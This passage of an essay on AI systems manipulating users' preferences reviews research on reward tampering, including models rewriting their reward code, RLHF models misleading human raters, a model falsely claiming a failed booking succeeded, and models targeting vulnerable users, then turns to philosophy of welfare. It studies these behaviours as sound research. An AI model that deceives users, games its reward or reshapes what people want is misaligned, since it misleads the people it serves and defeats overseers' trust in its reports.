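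A deeper obstacle is that too many explanations fit the same behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an explanation of someone's behavior into a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and includes her biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behavior. This would be true even if the observer knew what Ana would do in every possible situation.

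Their example is a poker player named Alice, who has a strong hand and decides to call, which ends the betting. Maybe she wants money and thinks she will probably win. Or maybe she is attracted to her opponent, Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her goals in this hand are opposite under the two explanations, but her move is the same.

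Choosing the simplest explanation of Alice's behavior doesn't rule out absurd ones, because some of them are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One of the simplest is that Alice wants nothing and just acts as she does. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation, so that she wants the opposite and is terrible at getting it, adds almost no length. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and the further argument that sensible explanations are longer is mostly qualitative.

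According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people work out what others want by relying on shared "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Such assumptions can work well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, Rawat and Rust (2026) report that researchers inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The methods they survey assume that people choose rationally. Even with that assumption, many reward functions fit the same behavior, which Rawat and Rust list as a basic problem for both fields. Assuming rationality is also safer for drivers choosing a road than for someone whose tutor is trying to change her preferences.

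The retraction test in the table also depends on a normative assumption. When Ana meets the Spanish speaker and takes back her stars, the natural interpretation is that she has discovered a mistake. But her behavior also fits the explanation that she really wanted easy lessons and an embarrassing conversation distorted her judgment. The first explanation is more convincing because most people trust a judgment more when the person making it knows the relevant facts. That is a good assumption, but nobody can infer it from her behavior.

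### Armstrong's test for overwritten wants

Armstrong uses the same split between wants and planning to describe what it means for an AI to overwrite someone's wants. In his example, an AI can secretly inject a man with heroin. The man chooses a feast if he isn't injected and more heroin if he is. Heroin gives him 1 unit of pleasure and the feast gives him a third of a unit. The feast also gives him 0.5 units of enjoyment, meaning pleasure that people would generally endorse as genuine, while heroin gives him none.

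One explanation is that the man is rational throughout, and wants enjoyment without the injection and pleasure with it. He then gets 1 after the injection, the most he could get, so the AI should inject him. Another explanation is that he wants enjoyment either way, and the injection forces him to choose heroin. He then gets 0, when the feast would have given him 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann call this shortfall regret, and say that an AI *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behavior leads to high regret.

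By this definition, Ana's tutor overrides her wants if she still wants conversation but the coaxing makes her choose drills. If she now wants drills instead, her regret is zero and the tutor has not overridden her wants. The test makes the disagreement precise, but someone has to decide what she wants before using it.

It also has no natural zero point. If Ana procrastinates and the tutor doesn't cure her of it, that too counts as an override, because she achieves less than she could have. An AI built to minimize regret would have a reason to make her a perfectly efficient student. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition doesn't yet capture ideas such as "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

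The AI's uncertainty about the right explanation doesn't reliably protect the person either. With the heroin numbers, an AI that maximizes expected reward gives the injection only if it considers the first explanation more than 50 percent likely. But an AI that can choose which wants to install can look for ones that are very easy to satisfy and hardly interfere with the old ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that overriding may then be worthwhile even if the new wants have only a small probability of being genuine.

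False beliefs can produce high regret too. If Ana wrongly thinks she is fluent and stops practicing, she does badly by her own wants, so high regret doesn't show whether her beliefs or her wants were changed. Armstrong has suggested another measure that might distinguish the two, which is whether a person would behave differently if she had different wants. A misinformed person would, because she still acts on her wants, however badly, whereas the man on heroin would choose more heroin whatever we suppose he wants.

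### Engineered fanatics and yes-men

Armstrong has also looked for signs of manipulation in the AI's objective. Suppose Ana's tutor earns points for achieving whatever goal she agrees to. It might expect 9 points for drills, 7 for grammar and 6 for conversation, so it makes her want only drills. If the designers then halve the points for drills, the tutor makes her want grammar instead. If the tutor were honestly trying to find out what Ana wants, changing the scoring scale wouldn't change its answer. So if what she ends up wanting depends on the scale, the tutor has probably caused her to want it.

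This would catch a tutor that produces what Armstrong calls an engineered fanatic, a person remade to pursue one particular goal, but not a tutor that turns Ana into a yes-man, who agrees to anything the AI suggests. A yes-man is useful under almost any scoring scale because the tutor could propose whichever goal scored highest at the time. The tutor would therefore make the same change to Ana whether drills were worth 9 points or 4.5.

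A yes-man can fit more than one row of the table. Ana might say yes without meaning it, believe whatever the tutor tells her about her progress, or adopt each new goal it proposes. She might do all of these on different days. Telling her the facts may not help. If a friend warns her that the tutor has been misleading her, she can ask the tutor whether that's true and believe its answer.

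## What has been observed in AI systems and the people who use them?

An AI like Ana's tutor is a practical problem only if training on ratings teaches systems to change people, and if people change enough to raise the ratings. Few experiments test both conditions. Some train a system on feedback and look at what it learns, often with a computer program in place of the person. Others instruct a chatbot to influence people and measure how much they change. Even if an instructed chatbot changes people a lot, a chatbot trained on ratings might never learn the same behavior.

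### Equipment and code

The evidence is most direct when the reward channel contains no person, as with the small language models that learned to give their own poor summaries top grades. To find out how much of this the reward caused, Africa and Ting also trained models that graded themselves but were rewarded according to an outside measure. Those models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. So more than half of the inflation looks like overconfidence the models had anyway, and the reward added the rest.

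The inflation also depended on how easy the work was to judge. When labeling film reviews as positive or negative, models that set their own reward overrated themselves by only about 0.20, and models whose grades didn't count hardly did so at all. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work on a vague task is likely to earn less reward, which makes a guaranteed top grade more attractive. One of their two models still got about three quarters of its single-digit sums right while inflating its grades, so a system can tamper and do its job at the same time. Tampering was very easy, though, since the model only had to write a higher number.

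In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, described in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with political flattery, and then gave it access to a file containing its own reward code. In rare cases the model rewrote the file. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) point out in *Alignment Tampering* that the file played no part in training, so rewriting it brought the model no reward. The model had apparently carried over a habit from the earlier tasks. This is a small piece of evidence that pleasing people and interfering with code are related behaviors, but Denison and colleagues had designed the earlier rewards to be easy to game.

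### Raters who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would have a similar effect on real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments, and nobody told them whether an output came from a model before or after the training.

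| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; a program imitating people who judged such arguments | 6 points | 41% | 65% |
| Questions; a program imitating general chatbot preferences | 9 points | 47% | 70% |
| Programming; passing two simple tests | 14 points | 30% | 48% |

In all three cases, training made the outputs harder to fault but hardly more correct. Before training, the question-answering model invented evidence that was sometimes nonsense, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the evidence it invented was plausible and its arguments were consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students had to rely on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs passed. One of these programs passed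 only 27 percent of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent, but its mistake was easy to find.

The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The training method alone doesn't explain it either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more correct and misled the judges much less often when they were wrong.

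In the previous section's terms, this is belief change, because the judges wanted to find the right answer throughout and would presumably have withdrawn their approval if someone had shown it to them. It is also good evidence that a system can learn to mislead people because of its reward, although the models never received the judges' ratings during training. They learned to satisfy programs that stood in for people, and the same tricks then worked on people. Judges given more than a few minutes might have caught more of the mistakes.

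### An update that users liked too much

A commercial product has gone wrong in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Tests before the release had looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off.

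In this case, real users' ratings helped train a widely used system to please them. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's account also doesn't establish whether the flattery changed what users believed or wanted, or only led them to give higher ratings.

### Finding the two percent

Some months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model held many conversations, and training then reinforced the answers with the best ratings and discouraged those with the worst. The updated model was used in the next round.

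Within a few rounds of training, the model was behaving badly in all four situations that Williams and colleagues set up. When users in a therapy-like chat wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, the model learned to encourage them. It learned to agree enthusiastically with users who asked political questions, however extreme their views. Other users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did, which raised their later ratings. The model learned not to mention the risks to these users. Williams and colleagues call this last setup unrealistic.

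In the fourth situation, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error brought bad ratings. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which changes the user's beliefs. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is close to what Ana's tutor does with the drills. The model can't give users what they want, so it tries to get them to want something else, as Arbital's entry on user maximization predicts.

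At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior. For the therapy chats, Williams and colleagues then made only some of them vulnerable and had the rest give good ratings to sensible advice. Even when just 2 percent were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while advising the others properly. Each conversation included background about the user, which suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The result was the same when the backgrounds no longer described the vulnerable users as gullible. Any detail that reliably went along with the ratings was enough for the model to tell the two groups apart, even if it didn't indicate who was easy to manipulate.

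This kind of targeting is hard to notice from outside. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. When Williams and colleagues let a model trained with 10 percent vulnerable users write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it was sometimes willing to deceive the user on the same grounds. A model's written reasoning isn't always what drives its answer, so it can't establish whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. Reading it would probably be a weak safeguard, since the model had learned to justify whatever earned high ratings.

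### What happened when they tried to fix it

Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behavior into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behavior fell only a little. But the model's scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked.

They then had another language model act as a judge and remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected answers as examples of what not to do. The judge often helped, but no version was reliably the best. In the therapy and politics chats it removed most of the openly harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

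The booking result is the most relevant to Ana. With the judge in place, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them. A judge can recognize a false claim that a ticket exists, but a doubtful question about the weather contains no false claim. The safeguard against changing users' beliefs had pushed the model toward something closer to changing what they wanted, which was harder to detect.

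None of this shows that a real person would have given up her trip, because the users were programs. Williams and colleagues say that repeating the experiment on people would be expensive and might be unethical. They found similar behavior in other models, the largest about three times the size of the first.

The conversations were also very short. Ana's tutor has to accept two sessions of bad ratings before its coaxing improves them, but these models were mostly trained to do well over one or two turns. So far, they have learned only manipulation that works quickly. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, the training became unstable and didn't make the harmful behavior significantly worse. They expect better training methods to change this.

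### Honest ratings, wrong lesson

A system's answers can also distort its training without changing the rater, which Hahm and colleagues call alignment tampering. Suppose Ana's tutor keeps recommending a particular brand of headphones in its good lessons but not in its sloppy ones. Ana prefers the good lessons because she learns more from them. But her ratings record only which lessons she preferred, not why, so the service may conclude that she likes hearing about the headphones and train the tutor to mention them all the time.

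Hahm and colleagues built a model that behaved this way. They trained it so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers didn't, mainly when the request included "can you". A stronger language model then compared the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 percent of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in about one pair in a thousand. When the content was otherwise similar, the rating model tended to prefer answers without the word, so its own bias doesn't explain the imbalance. Human raters produced much the same imbalance when comparing the model's answers. Training on these preferences raised the share of answers containing the word from 19 percent to nearly all.

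They got similar results with less innocent habits, including promoting Coca-Cola, claiming that one sex is superior, and seeking to keep the AI itself running. For these habits, they skipped the retraining and used a reward model, trained on the preferences, to pick the best of up to 16 answers. The word didn't spread when answers with and without it were about equally good, so the effect depended on the link to quality.

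Hahm and colleagues distinguish alignment tampering from reward tampering, in which a system manipulates the reward process to get more reward. In alignment tampering, the distorted process reinforces an unwanted trait. The distinction is useful, but "tampering" suggests more planning than the experiment shows. The researchers put the link between the word and quality into the model, and nothing indicates that the model was trying to preserve the word. Everitt and colleagues count interference with the feedback that trains a reward function as reward function tampering, so some cases may fit both descriptions. But Hahm and colleagues also used independent reward models to choose among the answers, and no reward function changed. The word still spread because the better answers contained it, even though those models slightly favored answers without it.

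Most of the attempted repairs reduced the bias but also lowered answer quality. Retraining the reward model on new answers suppressed the word by the fifth round, but the answers improved more slowly. Three other reward models were designed to resist this kind of error. With one, the word still appeared in every answer. The other two kept it to at most 59 and 67 percent of answers, but their answers beat the original model's only 64 and 70 percent of the time, compared with over 90 percent for the first. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether a link strong enough to cause this arises in normal training. If it does, protecting raters from manipulation won't be enough, because the error can occur without anyone manipulating them.

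### How far people's opinions move

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots instructed to be persuasive with skilled human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Top competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them, moved ratings by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

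AI's main advantage was how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. A system rewarded only for persuading would therefore have little incentive to be truthful.

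Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation can lead someone to give a good rating or donate without changing them for long.

Slow influence would suit Ana's tutor better, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something like it in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had a normal chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by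 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

This is the best evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily reshape people over time without their noticing. It applies less well to the tutor. Economic policy comes up only occasionally in ordinary conversation, but the tutor can make drills fun and conversation dull in every lesson, and it doesn't have to argue to do so. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's chatbot also followed instructions, whereas a system trained on results could keep only the approaches that worked.

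In the November 2026 essay *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli makes a broader case for doubt. Tadepalli argues that political campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can now use AI that out-argues experts, so its effects should be visible outside the laboratory, but finds no evidence of them. This may be partly because people in studies are paid to keep reading, whereas a campaign has to get and hold people's attention. A tutor, companion or work assistant already has its user's attention.

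In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that nearly 4,000 Americans were unsure about. The chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief, but a later correction reversed the increase. This supports the earlier claim that people take back a changed belief once they learn the facts. Telling the chatbot to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, personalized political conversations with AI made people less confident in their views for up to three weeks but didn't make them more confident. If that holds more widely, it would be easier for an AI to weaken someone's views than to turn her into one of Armstrong's engineered fanatics.

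### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured something closer to what a person wants for herself than a view about economic policy. About 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a large Llama model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. Warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user.

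At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference was 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. People also became sadder each week when their conversations ended, and this increase was slightly faster with the warm versions. After the month, people who had talked to a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group that had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

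Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a gap between wanting and liking, the same distinction that complicates the interpretation of the experiments with rats and the lever. People wanted more contact with the chatbot even though they felt less understood by it as the weeks passed. The warm versions improved their mood a little right after a conversation but had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health over the month.

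About 23 percent of participants, including some who had the cold versions, came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of around four percentage points. They estimate one additional case for every 11 people when the chatbot is warm and the conversations are emotional. Some people will also fall into this group by chance, because the method sorts them by whether two noisy measurements rise or fall. The sadness used to measure "wanting" rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so they may have been reacting to the ending more than to a desire that had been building for a month.

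Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that ordinary use of an AI can change what people want. It is also closer to Ana's case than a political argument would be, because some participants spent time with a companion and then wanted more, as Ana does with the drills, without anyone giving them reasons to want one.

The chatbot had not learned to do this, though. The researchers set its warmth, and it got no reward for anyone's attachment. But Kirk and colleagues give a reason to think normal training could push in the same direction. Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations, where a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage. Attachment and liking were both highest for moderately warm versions. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones scored higher on relationship-seeking, by about one point a year on a ten-point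 scale. Ratings may have caused that trend, but companies may also have decided that friendly products sell.

An experiment that tested both halves of the problem would train a chatbot on real people's ratings for weeks or months, then check whether the chatbot had learned to change what those people want and whether the change lasted after they stopped using it. If the chatbot did change what participants want, the researchers might not be able to reverse the change.

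## If a person's wants set the goal, can changing them count as tampering?

Even if an experiment found that a chatbot had changed what people want, someone would still have to decide whether the chatbot had damaged anything. This would be easy to decide for a thermometer, because a room has a temperature whether or not a thermometer hangs in it. If somebody holds a lighter to the bulb, the reading is wrong by a definite number of degrees. Ana's ratings are also readings of a sort, because they measure how well a lesson served what she wants. But what she wants may be part of what makes a lesson good for her. When the tutor gets her to love drills, it may have distorted her ratings, as the lighter distorts the reading, or it may have changed which lessons are good for her, as heating the room changes its actual temperature.

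The answer depends on how much normative authority Ana's wants have, meaning how far they settle what ought to be done for her rather than just being evidence about it. On an evidential view, her wish to hold conversations is only a sign that conversation would be good for her. On a constitutive view, the wish itself makes conversation good for her.

An argument by the philosopher David Enoch, which Sobel (2009) quotes and disputes in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, shows why this matters. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and there would be nothing to fix. By the same logic, nobody could tamper with such a watch, because turning its hands would change the time itself.

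### Tampering with respect to what?

Armstrong's reward button example leads to a similar point without any theory of what is good for people. Tricking an honest tester into pressing the button is wireheading, because the press stands in for the good behavior the researchers want. If the researchers' goal is instead to get a meddlesome inspector to press the button, tricking the inspector is just an efficient way to achieve it, not wireheading. Only what the researchers want differs between the two cases, so the verdict can't depend on the software and its behavior alone. Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative to a goal that somebody actually has.

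So whether Ana's tutor is wireheading depends on what the tutor is for. Coaxing her into drills is wireheading if its designers want her to speak Spanish, but if they only want contented subscribers, the tutor is doing its job, even though its code and lessons are the same. In the button example, the researchers know what they want, and the AI doesn't change their wants. But if the tutor's designers want whatever is good for Ana, the tutor may have changed the goal itself, and Armstrong's argument can't settle whether it has.

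One reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out that an addict who chooses heroin feels that he is getting what he wants, and that this looks like wireheading only to someone who judges his wants. Armstrong replied that people also do things without wanting to before, during or after, and gave his own news reading as an example. That is a good reply about compulsions, but it doesn't help with Ana, who likes her drills the whole way through.

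### Wants as evidence

The comparison with tampering fits best if wants are evidence of something else. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman criticizes attempts to define welfare in terms of preferences. According to *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), he and his coauthor McPherson defend welfare economics by claiming that preferences are good but fallible evidence of welfare, even if welfare consists in something else. On objective theories of the good, that something else could include health, knowledge and friendship, which would be good for people whether or not they wanted them.

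This view explains how people can want things that are bad for them, and why it is usually sensible to ask them what they want anyway, since they know their own lives better than anyone else does. It also explains what goes wrong when somebody plants a want. Suppose 80 percent of students who would be best off with drills ask for them, and 20 percent of other students do. A request for drills then quadruples the odds that drills are best for that student. Now suppose a tutor can get 90 percent of students in both groups to ask for drills. A request then leaves the odds unchanged, so the tutor has made it worthless as evidence, just as holding a lighter to a thermometer makes it useless for measuring the room's temperature.

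Changing someone's wants can also be like repairing a sensor. If conversation is good for Ana and she had signed up wanting only drills, a tutor that got her interested in conversation would have made her wants better evidence of what is good for her. On an evidential view, changing a person's wants is tampering only if it makes them a worse guide to her good.

That requires another way to find out what is good for her. People can check a thermometer against other thermometers. But Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, argues that Hausman's account doesn't justify any one measure of well-being more than another, which leaves policymakers without guidance when the measures disagree. Ana's stars might favor drills while a speaking test favors conversation, and calling both "evidence" doesn't help anyone choose. The 2015 critique of Hausman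 and McPherson also finds that they need to do more to show that people's preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available.

However, most objective lists include enjoyment, and what Ana enjoys depends on what she is like. By making her fond of drills, the tutor has made them somewhat better for her even by an objective standard. It has still changed her wants, the measure of her good, much more than it has improved her good itself.

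### What she would want if she knew more

Many philosophers don't want someone else's list to decide what is good for Ana. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* belongs to a tradition in which a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her informed preferences. As Sobel puts it, the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for her. A person's desires as they stand are a poor standard. Sobel gives the examples of a woman desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, and a person who has no wish to eat pineapple but would love it.

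Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, works out what the right sort might be. Lonnie is traveling abroad, feels miserable, and craves a glass of milk. He is in fact dehydrated, and milk would upset his stomach further. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and reasons faultlessly about how to reach his ends. The test is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, which is plenty of clear liquids. This can differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, since he has no use for more information, for example. Tad, another traveler in the same condition, already wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton thinks Tad's recovery shows that a person's good can explain what happens to him, which would be hard to understand if his good were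 just whatever he happened to want.

Enoch uses his watch example to challenge this whole approach, asking why we should bother to improve desires if they are what make things good. Sobel answers with an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavor a person likes best, a careful tester would have her clean her palate between samples, change the order, and make sure she hadn't just brushed her teeth. These precautions ensure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste, without assuming that some flavor is best for her regardless of what she likes. Information does the same for desires in general by making them desires for the option as it really is.

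I think Sobel's answer partly restores the comparison with tampering. Even if Ana's wants make lessons good or bad for her, a tutor that convinces her she is fluent has interfered with her judgment of the course, because she now gives it five stars in the false belief that it made her fluent.

The case of the drills is harder to judge. Ana-Plus would know that the tutor made conversation practice tedious on purpose, and what it would be like to chat with strangers in Madrid a year from now. If she would still want Ana to want conversation, then Ana's taste for drills is like the toothpaste example, and the comparison with sensor tampering holds. That seems likely enough soon after the coaxing, but Ana-Plus might also know all this and still choose the drills.

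Which she does may depend on when the idealizing starts. For Railton, certain facts about a person, including her existing tastes and her ability to acquire new ones, determine what is good for her. In a footnote, he ties her good at a given time to the facts that hold at that time, and sets aside the questions that arise when her interests evolve. The tutor changes these facts. An Ana-Plus who starts from the Ana who signed up may therefore disagree with one who starts from the Ana who loves drills, even though both know everything. Full information removes the effects of false beliefs, but it doesn't determine which Ana to start from.

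Yudkowsky's version has the same gap. In 2004, he proposed that a powerful AI should follow humanity's "extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished they were. The last condition helps, since Ana may wish she were someone who speaks Spanish, but a patient tutor could change that wish too. A reader of a later Yudkowsky essay imagined somebody reprogramming all of humanity to like murder, and asked whether the AI should extrapolate from people as they were when it was switched on or keep updating as they changed. Another reader wanted the AI to change everyone back. The first reader warned that a person from 1800 could have dismissed the case against slavery in the same way.

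Later wants sometimes deserve more trust than earlier ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral preferences shift over time, notes that a later decision may reflect a better-formed preference, but that in other cases an AI should perhaps ignore the change. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what caused the change, not only when it happened.

### The person who is here now

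A third position gives authority to whatever a person wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it puts her earlier plan ahead of what she wants now that she is hungry and has changed her mind. The case for obeying her is that her present self is the one living through the evening. People are also allowed to change, as when an adult gives up the violin even though her younger self would have objected.

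On this view, Ana's five-star ratings for drills are accurate, and her sign-up form records old wants that no longer set the goal. The comparison with tampering therefore seems to fail completely.

But it fails for only one version of the view. A tutor could respect Ana's present wants by giving her whatever she wants in each lesson. This tutor would have no reason to start coaxing her, because at that point she wants conversation and finds the coaxing pointless. Another tutor could try to maximize the total satisfaction of all the wants she will ever have, and would accept two sessions at 3 to get eight at 9. Both tutors can claim to give authority to present wants, but only the second has a reason to replace them.

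### "What Ana wants now" and "whatever Ana wants"

The instruction "do what Ana wants" has the same ambiguity. It could mean "serve what Ana wants now", in which case the tutor finds out what she wants now, which is conversation, and pursues it. Or it could mean "serve whatever Ana wants", which leaves the goal open, and the tutor might later determine it by changing what she wants.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008) shows where the second reading leads. A programmer tells an AI "Do what I want", and the AI ends up with these scores:

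| | 20 of X exist | 30 of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

If X is hard to get and Y, such as iron atoms, is easy, the AI makes the programmer want Y and then produces a great deal of it. Yudkowsky argues that the obvious repairs don't work. If the strength of a want no longer counts, the AI still gains by creating wants it can almost certainly satisfy. If the AI must not change the programmer at all, it can't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If the rules forbid only certain methods, the AI has a reason to look for others.

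Yudkowsky compares the two readings to two calculators. Given 2 + 3, one calculator works out "What is 2 + 3?" The other works out "What will this calculator output when someone presses 2 + 3?" The second can return 5 or 700 and be correct either way, because the right answer is whatever it outputs. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator. They ask how to keep their friends safe rather than how to make themselves want whatever happens, and they don't volunteer for a procedure that would make them want something easy to get.

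A reader objected that some people do volunteer to change their wants. Ascetics train themselves to want less, and plenty of people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader answered that these people change some wants to serve deeper ends, which they keep. If that's right, "serve what Ana wants now" doesn't forbid every change to her wants. She might be delighted with a tutor that made her enjoy irregular verbs, because that would help her hold conversations.

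The first reading has a difficulty of its own because it relies on the word "now". Commenting on the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the question a person is trying to answer has to include a date. If her preferences change later, did she mean something different before, or was she wrong at one of the two times? A tutor that always served the wants Ana had when she signed up would hold her to them even if she later changed her mind for excellent reasons.

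If a person's wants set the goal, they are more like a thermostat's dial than a thermometer. The dial doesn't report anything, so no setting is false. An AI that has to make the room match the dial can heat the room or turn the dial, and turning the dial doesn't falsify a reading. The people who live there can still object, because the dial was theirs to turn. A constitutive view allows the same objection to Ana's tutor, but the objection is about who may change her wants and how, so checking readings for accuracy would never reveal it.

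### Bob and Diana

Perhaps the search for Ana's real wants is a mistake. Carroll and colleagues, drawing on work by philosophers including Derek Parfit and Richard Pettigrew, suspect there may be no single correct way to weigh the wants a person has at different times. Many papers assume otherwise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), for example, counts it as an alignment failure when an AI gets rewards for going against users' "true" preferences.

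Some psychological evidence supports the doubters. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. People favor a medical treatment more when told the chance of survival than when told the equivalent chance of death. Choosing something can also make people like it more, mostly when their preferences were already weak. If Ana picked "conversation" on the sign-up form because it was the first box, she had very little preference for the tutor to overwrite.

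Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and one reward function. Their extension, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of the person's possible cognitive states. An action can now change the state of the world *s*, the person's cognitive state θ, or both. Each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>, which scores every step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. So the model can represent what Bob thinks today of a future in which somebody has misled him and he is happy.

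A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward when *R*<sub>θ</sub> scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

Bob's situation is the smallest example. At each step, the AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist if it showed them and his original self if it did nothing.

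Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. At each step, her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized, she wants the AI to nudge her even at times when she is tired and won't want it.

Carroll and colleagues give both of them the same numbers:

| Whose wants score the step | AI does nothing | AI influences |
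|---|---|---|
| Original Bob, or tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob, or energized Diana | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI either always influences or never does. If each step gets the score that the person would give it at the time, *n* steps of doing nothing earn 10*n*. Influence earns −100 at first and 100 at each step after that, or 100*n* − 200. Doing nothing wins over two steps, 20 to 0, and influence wins over three, 100 to 30. Over ten steps, the totals depend heavily on whose wants do the scoring:

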